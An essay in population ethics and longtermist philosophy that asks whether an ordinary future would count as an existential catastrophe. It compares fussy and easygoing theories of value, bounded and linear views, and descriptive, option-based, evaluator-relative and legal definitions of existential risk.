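A theory of value is easygoing if many likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and fussy if very few are, say fewer than 1 per cent. The likely futures here are those in which humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

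One argument for fussiness is that a single mistake can destroy most of the value of a future, even if everyone in it is content. People might own artificial minds as they now own software, and leave them much worse off than they could have been. Or artificial minds might get the vote, outnumber humans and end up running society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. A hedonist, for whom only the quality of experience matters, might see a civilisation of artists and scholars as a waste of resources that could have supported machines in constant bliss. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would think the opposite. The description of Common-sense Utopia leaves most of these questions open, and any answer could mean losing most of the possible value on some reasonable view.

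Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how such mistakes could combine. In it, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best quarter of futures score above 0.034, and the best one in a thousand above 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent score above 0.24, half that threshold.

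The essay defines the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, but the figure it uses, 0.48, is the 99.9th percentile. The 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, and only 0.6 per cent of futures reach half of that, so the correction strengthens the essay's argument.

The model's assumptions matter more than the percentile. If a wise civilisation tended to do well at everything, so that a single draw set all five factors, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. If the factors were independent but added instead of multiplied, the figure would be roughly 60 per cent. The model multiplies them because one serious failing can spoil something otherwise good. For example, the life of a person with severe depression may be closer to an average life than to the best one, even if it is going well in every other respect. That seems right for depression, but less obviously right for, say,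 a lack of cultural diversity in a world of happy and free people.

### Value without a ceiling

The second argument for fussiness sorts theories by how value grows as civilisation uses more resources. On a linear view, using twice as many resources equally well produces twice as much value. The total view is the standard example.

Linear views are fussy partly because the universe is large. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Common-sense Utopia needs only one star system, out of about 10²² that humanity could reach.

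Even a very large civilisation could miss most of the possible value, because some uses of resources may be much better than others. Forethought calls the strong version of this claim Extremity of the Best. It holds that the most efficient uses of resources produce far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. Forethought's paper defines the gap as more than a thousandfold between the best uses and the average of the other uses that do some good. If that is true, a civilisation that spread across every galaxy but used its resources in an ordinary way would miss more than 99.9 per cent of the possible value.

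People's reports of their own lives provide some evidence for a difference of this kind. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

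People's attitudes to gambles also count against the thousandfold claim. Suppose you can choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years that are neutral overall. If you prefer the guarantee, you don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than your own best. But you may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and other minds might be capable of much more.

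Moorhouse and MacAskill thought in 2025 that a very unequal distribution was likely, but Forethought's 2026 paper, which MacAskill co-wrote, recommends agnosticism about the thousandfold claim. The difference matters little to whether linear views are fussy. If the best use of a galaxy were only ten times as good as the typical use, a civilisation that used every galaxy in the typical way would still achieve just 10 per cent of the value possible. A linear view is easygoing only if typical uses are at least half as good as the best ones and people use most of the universe.

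Linear views also face a serious objection, because they imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed Common-sense Utopia. Many philosophers regard this implication as fanatical, and it is a reason to think value has an upper limit.

### Value with a ceiling

Suppose that x measures the good in a future, in units of one flourishing star system, and that the future's value is x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Common-sense Utopia, with x = 1, scores 0.5, and ten such systems score 0.91. The formula is only an illustration, but other functions with a low ceiling behave similarly. A view like this looks easygoing, since humanity can get close to the maximum with a tiny share of the available resources.

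A view with a ceiling stops being easygoing if x includes everything good in the universe. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. If they already contribute 1,000 units, then adding one flourishing system raises the value by 0.000000997 and adding ten raises it by 0.00000988, which is 9.9 times as much. If humanity were alone, ten systems would be worth only 1.8 times as much as one. With enough life elsewhere, a view with a ceiling ranks humanity's options almost exactly as a linear view does, and is just as fussy. The importance of what we do now would also depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared, which Forethought finds absurd.

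Alternatively, x could measure only the difference that humanity makes, but such a view can rank a worse universe above a better one. Suppose that other civilisations contribute either 0 or 10 units, with equal probability, and that humanity has two plans. The first adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. The second adds 21 if the others contribute nothing and 1 if they contribute 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11. The second plan is clearly better, since it gives equal chances of 11 and 21 rather than 10 and 20. Yet scoring only humanity's contribution gives the first plan 0.91 and the second 0.73.

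Someone who accepts this still has to decide how to combine good and bad. She could count them jointly, by subtracting the bad from the good and applying the formula to the difference, or separately, by applying the formula to each and then subtracting. The table shows the results for three futures, assuming that a system full of suffering is as bad as a flourishing one is good, and that the limit on badness is the same size as the limit on goodness. It leaves out differences in how well people use each flourishing system.

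| View | Common-sense Utopia | All 10²² systems flourish except one, which is full of suffering | Two-thirds flourish, one-third full of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | almost 0 | almost 100% | 33% |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | almost 0 | almost 100% | 33% |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, counted separately | 50% | 50% | almost 0 |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, counted jointly | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

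On the separate view, a single bad system among 10²² brings the future down to the borderline. That is the same proportion as spending four hundred-millionths of a dollar of the world's $400 trillion in wealth on doing harm. If badness had no limit, or a much lower one, even less would be enough. This view is fussy because it requires a future with almost nothing bad in it.

Only the joint view is easygoing, and it has a strange consequence. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of suffering and exactly enough galaxies of flourishing to balance them has a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding one Common-sense Utopia around a single star raises that value to 50 per cent, although the change is tiny compared with everything else in that future. If badness also has no limit, the joint view may favour extinction, for the reasons given in the section on futures that contain more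 suffering than good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and rather implausible subset of the possible views. They argue by elimination, so their conclusion depends on the surviving views being more plausible than the rejected ones. Someone who finds a 0.001 per cent gamble with humanity's existence harder to accept than a future that tips from worthless to good could reasonably keep the joint view. The argument also leaves out views that can't rank every pair of futures, which Moorhouse and MacAskill say further work should examine.

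### Not knowing which view is right

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence equally among three utilitarian views: one with no upper or lower limit on value, one with only an upper limit, and one with both. Common-sense Utopia is worth 0.01 per cent of the best feasible future on the first view and 80 per cent on each of the others. The average is (0.01 + 80 + 80)/3, or about 53 per cent (the essay gives 54). If she accepted this average, she would consider Common-sense Utopia just good enough to be mostly great.

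The average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, but nothing in the views requires this. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this assumption with an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who averaged in this way would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices of a fixed size, such as whether to save a thousand lives. It seems wrong for a view to lose influence because more is at stake.

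They suggest comparing the views in pairs. The first two views agree about how bad any given amount of suffering is, since neither puts a floor on badness. The two views with a ceiling agree about how much better the ceiling is than extinction. In the example, the worst feasible future is as far below extinction as the best is above it on the first view, but 10,000 times as far on the second. If these two views agree about how bad the worst future is, the gap between extinction and the best future must be 10,000 times as large on the first view as on the others. Common-sense Utopia is then worth about 0.03 per cent on average, instead of 53 per cent.

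The method also affects which policy to choose. Suppose one policy gives a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 90 per cent chance of Common-sense Utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A riskier policy gives a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. The table shows the scores of both policies under the two methods, assuming the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

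| Method | Common-sense Utopia | Safer policy | Riskier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap between extinction and best future on every view | 53 | 53 | −33,270 |
| Comparison in pairs | 0.03 | 5 | 50 |

A person with the same beliefs should think the riskier policy is far worse than extinction under one method and ten times as good as the safer policy under the other. A third method adjusts the views so that the value of possible futures varies equally widely under each view. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that this makes the policies almost equally attractive, with the safer one slightly ahead.

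They tentatively think the better methods give the unbounded view more influence in choices among futures that are better than extinction. Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling would then be nearly as fussy as someone sure it has none. One reply is that, on the unbounded view, the possible universes that matter most are those where people could create far more value than they can in ours, perhaps infinitely more. If we compare the views before assuming anything about what the universe is like, the unbounded view should perhaps have little influence on choices in ours. Also, if the view with the highest stakes dominates, ever more extreme views could take its place, and the same difficulty arose for Dichotomy.

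### Whether the default future is an existential catastrophe

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, represents the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. He suggests figures close to his own view, with Surviving above 80 per cent and Flourishing below 10 per cent. If they were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value of the future would be 8 per cent of the value of the best feasible one.

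Eliminating all the risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. With 99 per cent for Surviving and 1 per cent for Flourishing, the ratio is almost 10,000. These ratios compare the gains from solving each problem completely, not how much progress anyone can make on it. MacAskill accepts that improving the surviving futures is probably harder, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

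If humanity's potential is the best feasible future, a civilisation that permanently settles for one a tenth as good has lost 90 per cent of its potential. That would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died or felt any loss. The future we ordinarily expect would also be a catastrophe, and we could avoid one only by doing much better.

If we instead measure loss from present expectations, the default future is not a catastrophe, because someone who expects 8 per cent and gets 10 per cent has lost nothing.

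A Flourishing of 10 per cent is an average. It could mean that every surviving future is worth 10 per cent, or that one in ten is worth 100 per cent and the others almost nothing. In the second case, an event that permanently locked in one of the nearly worthless futures would destroy almost all of the expected value, so the expected-value definition would also count it as an existential catastrophe. The second case is probably closer to the truth for someone with a linear view, because almost all of her expected value comes from a small chance of a vast and well-used universe. She would have to say that it would be an existential catastrophe if a treaty made Common-sense Utopia permanent and confined it to the solar system, and she could say this without referring to the best feasible future. Someone with the joint view would disagree, because she thinks the treaty preserves much of the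 possible value.

This also makes it harder to separate Surviving from Flourishing. If Surviving means avoiding a future of almost no value, then on a linear view a permanent Common-sense Utopia counts as a failure to survive. The 80 per cent figure fits a narrower list of disasters, such as extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and plainly isn't meant to cover such a utopia.

The toy model and the illustrative figures also leave out futures worse than extinction. If one of the five factors could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, half of all futures would have negative value and the average would be zero. If Flourishing were −5 per cent, raising Surviving from 80 to 100 per cent would reduce expected value from −4 to −5, but improving the futures in which humanity survives would still help.

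MacAskill accepts that such futures matter. He classes risks of astronomical suffering as failures of Flourishing, and in draft work he estimates that bad things such as suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as comparable good things. He still suspects, though he is "far from certain", that pursuing very good futures usually has a higher priority, because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and because ways to reduce the worst risks are hard to find. The exact weight matters, since a future with nine parts good to one part bad is positive at a weight of four and negative at a weight of ten.

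### How people might hit a narrow target

A view of what is valuable is fussy if few futures are mostly great when nobody makes a special effort. Even on a fussy view, the chance of a mostly great future could be much higher if people come to know what is best and try to achieve it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to making aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce one, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to make them.

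They might do so if nearly everyone came to hold the correct moral view and cared enough to act on it. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and much of their disagreement is about facts, which advanced AI could help to settle. But Forethought points out that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them may disappear once people are rich enough to pursue their final aims. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are similar now may grow far apart as people reflect more.

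According to the essay, people are unlikely to agree on what is valuable, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so alien that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If there are none, each person's standard is something like what she would value after reflecting in the way she prefers, and agreement would require different people to reach almost exactly the same standard. Even two hedonists might disagree about which kinds of mind and experience produce the most happiness per unit of energy, and on a fussy view that disagreement is enough to lose most of the value by one of their standards.

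Trade looks more promising. Suppose that most people think Common-sense Utopia is nearly perfect and a minority are totalists. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. If the totalists are right, the correct view might then guide how most of the universe is used, even if few people held it.

Trade works best between people who want different things. Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible, each to worship a different god, have little to offer each other. So if the correct view is linear, much depends on how many resources its supporters start with relative to other groups with unlimited wants. Forethought guesses that if one person in a million has the right altruistic preferences, they might make up about ten in a million of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind.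 Trade would add little to such a small share.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them to extract concessions from someone who does. If people carried out even a few such threats, most of the value would be lost on the separate view, and also on a linear view that gave suffering much more weight. On the joint view, most of the value would remain unless bad things had very heavy weight. Trade could also fail if a small group seized power and included nobody with the correct view, or if a majority banned what a minority valued most.

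MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. According to Forethought, arguments like these moved him to nearly 10 per cent, and closer study brought him back to between 5 and 10. These are personal judgements that the essay does not derive. But a change from below 1 per cent to 10 considerably weakens the case for concentrating on Flourishing. If Surviving is at 80 per cent, the Flourishing problem goes from being about 400 times as large as the Surviving problem to 36 times as large.

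### Whether to aim at the best

Even if most of the possible value lies in a few futures, aiming at them might be a mistake. If humanity will probably miss them, it could do more good by improving the future it is likely to get. The steps that improve an ordinary future may even make the best ones harder to reach.

Expected value already allows for this. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 95 per cent chance of one worth 10 per cent as much. The expected value is 14.5 per cent. A plan to hand all power to one trusted leader might raise the first chance to 6 per cent but reduce the value of the other futures from 10 to 8 per cent, because the leader would probably turn out to be bad. The expected value would fall to 13.5 per cent, so the plan would be a mistake. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, going from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much as going from 45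 to 55, even though only the second crosses the line into a mostly great future.

That answer is less reassuring on a linear view. If the other futures are worth almost nothing, making them worse loses almost no value, and raising the chance of the best future from 5 to 6 per cent outweighs nearly any damage to them. The objection then becomes a version of the complaint about fanaticism. One reply is that a better expected value doesn't always make an action right, and MacAskill says that people should weigh other moral considerations, including special obligations to people alive today. But anyone who replies this way concedes that the policy with the highest expected value may be one that decent people should refuse.

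Forethought argues that seeking power for yourself, because you trust only your own values to pick the right target, is usually a poor strategy even by those values. If nobody else would ever share your values, and you have a billionth of all power, increasing your power a hundredfold would give you only about a ten-millionth of the total. If many people would come to agree with you after good reflection, you can probably do more by helping to make that reflection possible. This assumes that a similar amount of value is at stake in the two cases.

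MacAskill recommends aiming for a state he calls viatopia, from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In such a state, existential risk would be very low, many moral outlooks would flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully and keep many futures open. He says it would be a great mistake to commit now to a particular picture of the ideal society.

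Common-sense Utopia fits much of that description, since it is free, peaceful, safe and diverse, and its scientists are still learning. Someone with a linear view objects to it only if it is permanent. If its people could later decide to settle other galaxies, or change their minds about what a good life is, she should value it for the futures it might lead to, and might think it one of the best positions humanity could reach this century.

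## Definitions meant to avoid taking sides on value

People who disagree about space settlement, suffering or the worth of extra happy lives could discuss existential catastrophes more easily with a definition that needs few value judgements. Such a definition could take four main forms. It could count only extinction, extinction plus any collapse or lock-in from which humanity cannot recover, or the loss of humanity's ability to choose among futures. Or it could keep a word like "value" and let each person decide what that word covers.

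### Counting only extinction

The simplest definition comes from the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which called an existential risk one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes this definition and points out that its criteria are objective, whereas Bostrom's definition is normative throughout.

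The best argument for defining existential risk as extinction risk is that people with very different values can apply the definition together. A totalist and a contractualist can both tell whether anyone is left alive, so they can pool their evidence about the risk. They also don't need to argue about a threshold, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord are right that extinction is "a natural division". A population of zero differs from a population of one thousand in a way that one thousand does not differ from two thousand.

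The remaining value judgement is about which successors would count as humanity surviving. Greaves accepts any intelligent, sentient successors, because she thinks those two traits make humans special among the species now on Earth. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and no other species has a realistic prospect of settling other planets. The words "intelligent" and "sentient" are descriptive, but she chose them because she thinks those traits matter morally. Someone who cares above all about human culture, or about the biological species, would accept different successors.

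IEET asks whether "intelligent life" includes chimpanzees, supposing they survive a long volcanic winter that kills all humans. Chimpanzees are sentient and fairly intelligent, so we need to say how much intelligence is enough. Their descendants' prospects might also matter. If those descendants were nearly certain to build a civilisation within ten million years, someone who holds the total view might regard the volcanic winter as little more than a delay. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that intelligence rarely evolves, which is a reason to doubt that chimpanzees' descendants would build a civilisation.

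In a note, Greaves raises a harder case, in which a non-sentient AI takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI then creates many beings of another kind who live very well. She thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe. But if the AI waited a century before creating them, Earth-originating sentient life would have gone extinct in the meantime. Under her wording, that would be an existential catastrophe unless "extinction" means an end with no later revival. She can decide the case only by asking what she wanted the definition to protect, which is a future with many good lives.

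The word "premature" can also require a value judgement. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, and she counts definitions in terms of premature extinction as purely descriptive. Everyone can agree that dying out at the heat death of the universe is not premature. But the contented society that never leaves Earth dies out when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and whether that is too early depends on whether its members should have moved elsewhere. A fixed date, such as the year 3000, would remove the judgement, but then a disaster in 3001 wouldn't count, however much was lost.

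### Counting whatever humanity cannot recover from

Under a broader definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that leaves humanity extinct, or collapsed or locked in with almost no chance of ever recovering. This includes the inescapable dictatorship, which the extinction-only definition leaves out. Convergence Analysis favors including such nearly complete losses in the term, although the word "destruction" in Ord's definition could suggest only complete ones.

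The argument for it is that mistakes people can't repair deserve more caution than ones they can, whatever one's values. Whether a loss is repairable also looks like a question for historians, engineers and ecologists. For example, Arepo quotes the worry that survivors of a collapse would find it harder to industrialise than our ancestors did if the most accessible coal, oil and minerals were already gone. Geologists can investigate that without a theory of what is valuable.

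These definitions can't specify what would count as recovery, though. Suppose that a nuclear war destroys industry, and the survivors' descendants eventually number 500 million. They have farms, cities, printing and a flourishing literature, but they never regain electricity. Someone who values art and a stable political life may think humanity has recovered, while someone who expected it to settle the galaxy will think it never did. Or suppose that industry returns in full, but under a hereditary caste system that nobody can overthrow. Humanity has then recovered if recovery means regaining today's output, but not if it means regaining today's freedoms.

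Arepo suggests a way to avoid these questions. If humanity never regains advanced technology, it stays confined to Earth and dies out much sooner than it could have. Arepo argues that this early extinction accounts for the vast majority of the loss, and that the lower quality of life in the meantime matters little by comparison, as does even a delay of 10 million years before humanity succeeds. For most purposes, we could therefore class a permanent failure to recover as premature extinction, and we would not have to define recovery separately.

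This simplification also relies on a theory of value. On the total view, a few thousand years of poor lives matter very little compared with trillions of lives in space. On the average view, only the average quality of life matters, so humanity ending early may be no loss. The argument does not apply to a tyranny that spreads through space and lasts as long as the stars.

The word "recovery" also assumes that the change was for the worse. If every country abolished slavery and made its return impossible, humanity would be in a state that it could never leave, but nobody would say that it had failed to recover. A definition based only on permanence must therefore either add that the state is bad or accept that some existential catastrophes are good.

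Greaves mentions that one might add irreversibility to an evaluative definition, along with a condition about the source of the disaster, such as badly managed new technology. Used this way, irreversibility narrows a class of events that we have already judged to be terrible, but it cannot replace that judgement.

### Counting lost options

Bostrom argues that because we are uncertain about what is valuable, we should preserve, and ideally improve, our ability to find out and to steer towards it. This suggests a definition of existential risk that does not need to say which future is good. He adds that we may not even be able to imagine the best things humanity could achieve. On his view, the most promising way to a valuable future is therefore to make sure that a later humanity has great powers and is disposed to use them wisely, which requires avoiding existential catastrophes.

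Bostrom uses the value of keeping humanity's options open as a reason to prevent existential catastrophes, but we could also use it to define them. An existential catastrophe would be an event that permanently removes most of humanity's ability to choose among futures and to correct its mistakes. This definition is attractive because people with opposed values can all want to protect that ability. A totalist, a Thomist and an environmentalist may each expect that later generations, with more time to think, will adopt her view.

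The objection is that the survivors may not use their options well. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that people have given far too much weight to what it calls the naive argument, as applied to people who give priority to preventing suffering. On the naive argument, our descendants will be in a much better position to decide than we are. If they concluded that a suffering-focused view is right, they could choose not to settle space, or settle it only with great care, so we would have almost nothing to lose by surviving.

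For example, suppose you give 20 per cent credence to a view on which settling space is worth 100, and 80 per cent to a suffering-focused view on which it is worth −100. Assume that a point is worth the same on both views, and that staying on Earth and going extinct are both worth 0. If our descendants are certain to settle space whatever they learn, survival is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60. If they are certain to discover which view is right and act on it, survival is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20.

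The value of survival therefore depends on how likely our descendants are to find the truth and follow it. If the chance of this is w, and otherwise they settle space regardless, survival is worth 80w − 60, which is better than extinction only if w is above 75 per cent. If your credence in the optimistic view were 1 per cent instead of 20, w would have to be above about 99 per cent. So the more pessimistic you are about the future, the more you need the argument from option value, but the more confident you must be in our descendants for it to succeed.

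A defender can reply that extinction also removes any chance to put things right, and that some of our descendants could prevent the worst outcomes without all of them agreeing. But this reply relies on a prediction of how people will behave, so the loss of options becomes one consideration in a forecast. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, a thesis on whether reducing extinction risk is good, Rozendal (2019) judges that option value is neither clearly positive nor large.

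An option can have negative value because people can use it to make things worse. Suppose a constitution has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one. The future is worth 100 if it is and 40 if it isn't. If nobody can ever amend the constitution, its expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If people can amend it, and would correct a bad constitution half the time, the expected value rises to 91. But they might also spoil a good one, reducing the future's value to 40. If they would do so more than about 21 per cent of the time, the power to amend lowers the expected value overall. Ordinary constitutions make some rights hard to repeal for the same reason.

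We also cannot measure the loss by counting options. A law that bans slavery forever removes many possible futures, while a regime can restrict its subjects' freedom and still let them choose among a million brands of soap. To say that the loss of freedom under the regime is the serious one, we have to say which options are worth having. Definitions that use the word "mistake" require the same judgement, because someone has to know, or at least be able to find out, that things went wrong.

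As with potential, we also have to decide whose options count. If a dictator's choices are humanity's choices, his takeover removes very few options, since he could still free everyone tomorrow. To count it as a catastrophe, we have to hold that the power to choose should be spread among many people, a view that most of us share but a dictator's supporters do not.

### Letting each person fill in the values

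Another approach accepts that people have different values and makes the definition relative to them. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* attributes such a definition of catastrophes in general to the philosopher Martin Peterson. Suppose that a function u measures how desirable an agent finds each outcome. There is then some threshold n such that an outcome o is catastrophic for that agent if and only if u(o) ≤ n. The agent can be a person, a group or a society, if the society has a collective preference that such a function can represent. In Peterson's more complex versions, whether an outcome is catastrophic depends on how far it falls short of the best possible outcome, or of the highest expected utility available.

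We can treat the expected-value definition the same way. An event is an existential catastrophe *for someone* if, by her values, it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. A fraction works better here than Peterson's simple threshold because a percentage can mean the same thing to two people whose utility scales differ. But the definition requires each of them to value the future above extinction.

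The argument for this approach is that people can use it before philosophers agree about value. It also makes disagreements explicit. Someone who rejects totalism can still agree that a treaty against settling space would be an existential catastrophe by totalist standards.

Someone still has to decide whose values to use. A person can use her own, but a government trying to reduce existential risk has to choose one evaluator or combine the values of many people, and choosing how to combine them is itself a decision about fairness. If 60 per cent of citizens would regard the treaty as a disaster and 40 per cent as a triumph, a majority vote would classify it as a disaster, but a method that accounts for how strongly people feel may classify it as a triumph.

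The approach also cannot exclude evaluators with terrible values. If a fanatic thinks that only his regime's rule makes the future worth having, its overthrow is an existential catastrophe by his standard. We could admit only reasonable evaluators, but then we would need to say which values are reasonable. Bostrom's definition excludes the fanatic by using an ethically warranted standard, but people who disagree about ethics then also disagree about when the term applies.

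An evaluator's verdicts also depend on how she groups events into outcomes. Stefánsson contrasts a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to days of national mourning, with a year in which 552 people died on the country's roads. Few would call the road deaths a catastrophe. On Peterson's definition, they could be one if we counted them as a single outcome, as we might if they all resulted from one decision to raise the speed limit. Similarly, the verdict on the ten successive losses of 20 per cent depends on whether the evaluator counts them as one outcome.

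### Three events

We can compare the four approaches on three events:

- A pandemic kills everyone on Earth within a year, and no successors take humanity's place.
- Every country ratifies a world constitution that guarantees peace, free elections and personal liberty. It also keeps all other star systems as untouched wilderness. Machines enforce it, and nobody will ever be able to amend it. People live as well as they would have otherwise.
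- A war kills 95 per cent of people and destroys industry. At the time, the evidence gives an 80 per cent chance that advanced civilisation will return. It does so after 10,000 years, and the future then goes as it would have gone without the war.

The last three rows of the table apply the evaluator-relative definition with a threshold of 50 per cent. They assume that humanity would otherwise have settled space, and that a collapse without recovery would be worth almost nothing. For the average view, they also assume that future lives will be better than past ones.

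| Definition | Pandemic | Constitution | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Yes | No | No |
| No recovery | Yes | Only if a good lock-in counts | No |
| Lost options | Yes | Only if the lost options were worth having | No |
| Evaluator with the total view | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluator with the average view | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator who counts only people now alive | Yes | No | Yes |

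The pandemic column makes agreement look easier than it is. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than good would not count even the pandemic as an existential catastrophe, unless she also counted the suffering the pandemic itself caused. The first three definitions would still require her to call it one, and she could do so only as a label that did not imply the future was worth saving.

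The approaches treat the constitution differently because it is irreversible without being obviously bad. The extinction-only definition excludes it, which will satisfy the constitution's admirers but not the totalist, who thinks it loses almost all of the future's value. The definitions based on recovery and options were supposed to cover lock-ins without a theory of value, but we can't apply them to the constitution without one. If we read them literally, so that any permanent arrangement counts, a permanent ban on torture would also be an existential catastrophe.

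Nearly all the verdicts on the collapse agree, for a reason many people would find chilling. If humanity's future would have lasted a billion years, a 10,000-year collapse takes up only a thousandth of 1 per cent of it. On the total view, the expected loss at the time of the war is about 20 per cent, nearly all of it from the chance that civilisation never returns. But billions of people die in the war, and some 400 generations live without modern medicine. Someone who counts only people now alive puts the loss at 95 per cent or more, because that proportion of them die.

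If the chance of recovery had been 1 per cent instead of 80, the war would count both for the totalist and under the recovery-based definition, as the takeover with an escape hatch does.

### Purely descriptive definitions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. She considers two reasons for wanting one. First, people in some settings, particularly scientific ones, discourage the explicit use of evaluative concepts, and a descriptive definition might make existential risk easier to discuss there. Second, descriptive and evaluative definitions work differently when people disagree about values.

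She doubts that either reason is enough. For science, she thinks the natural approach is to let the concept be evaluative and use it to pick out events that deserve study, such as a lock-in caused by AI. Researchers can then analyse those events in less loaded terms. An epidemiologist would estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone, and a political scientist the chance that a regime lasts a thousand years, without needing the term "existential catastrophe". Cremer and Kemp separate the study of risks from the ethics of extinction for a similar purpose.

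Greaves argues that a definition can only move disagreement from one place to another. Suppose one person holds the total view and another thinks painless extinction would be no loss. Under the extinction-only definition, they agree that the end of humanity would be an existential catastrophe but disagree about how bad existential catastrophes are. Under an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are extremely bad but disagree about whether the end of humanity would be one. Greaves does not see either arrangement as clearly better for useful discussion.

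Which definition is more convenient seems to depend on what people are trying to do together. Suppose that three researchers with the last three outlooks in the table agree that this century carries a 1 per cent chance of the pandemic, a 5 per cent chance of the constitution and a 2 per cent chance of the collapse, and that at most one of these will happen. Under the extinction-only definition, they all report an existential risk of 1 per cent. Under the evaluator-relative one, the totalist reports 6 per cent, the researcher with the average view 1 per cent, and the one who counts only people now alive 3 per cent. Anyone who averaged these figures as rival forecasts would get 3.3 per cent, which measures nothing. The descriptive definition is clearly better for pooling forecasts, but the researchers also need their own weights to decide what to prevent, and the 1 per cent figure leaves out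 the event that worries the totalist most.

Descriptive definitions also tend to become evaluative as people improve them. Stefánsson describes a definition from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney that seems to require only counting deaths. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that could kill more people is more catastrophic. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. But some losses destabilise a society or an ecosystem more than others, and Stefánsson argues that the definition is plausible only if we read "fatality" very broadly, possibly as broadly as total welfare loss. On that last reading, we need to know what welfare is and how to add it up.

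Another limitation of Keeney's definition is that it requires precise probabilities. Stefánsson notes that we lack these for the risks from AI and geoengineering, so even if the definition avoids disputes about value, we can't use it to determine whether those risks are catastrophic.

### The term in ordinary use and in law

We could ask what people already mean by "existential risk" instead of choosing a definition by argument. In *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter ask how people ordinarily understand and use the term, and how that usage might inform lawmakers who want to regulate such risks. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group that studies how law can protect future generations, listed the paper among its work for 2022.

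The question matters because courts often give an undefined word in a statute its ordinary meaning. Suppose a law tells an agency to reduce existential risk without defining the term. If most people take it to mean the risk of human extinction, the agency may have no authority to act against a permanent dictatorship, which Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would all include. If most people apply the term to anything that threatens the survival of a country or a company, as journalists often do, the agency might have far more authority than legislators intended.

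Ordinary usage could settle how a judge should read that statute, but not which events the legislature ought to care about. Even if a large majority of people used the term only for extinction, they might still be appalled by the dictatorship and want the government to prevent it. A legislature can avoid the problem by naming the events it means, such as extinction, the collapse of industry or a regime that nobody can remove. Its members would still have to vote on whether the world constitution belongs on the list.
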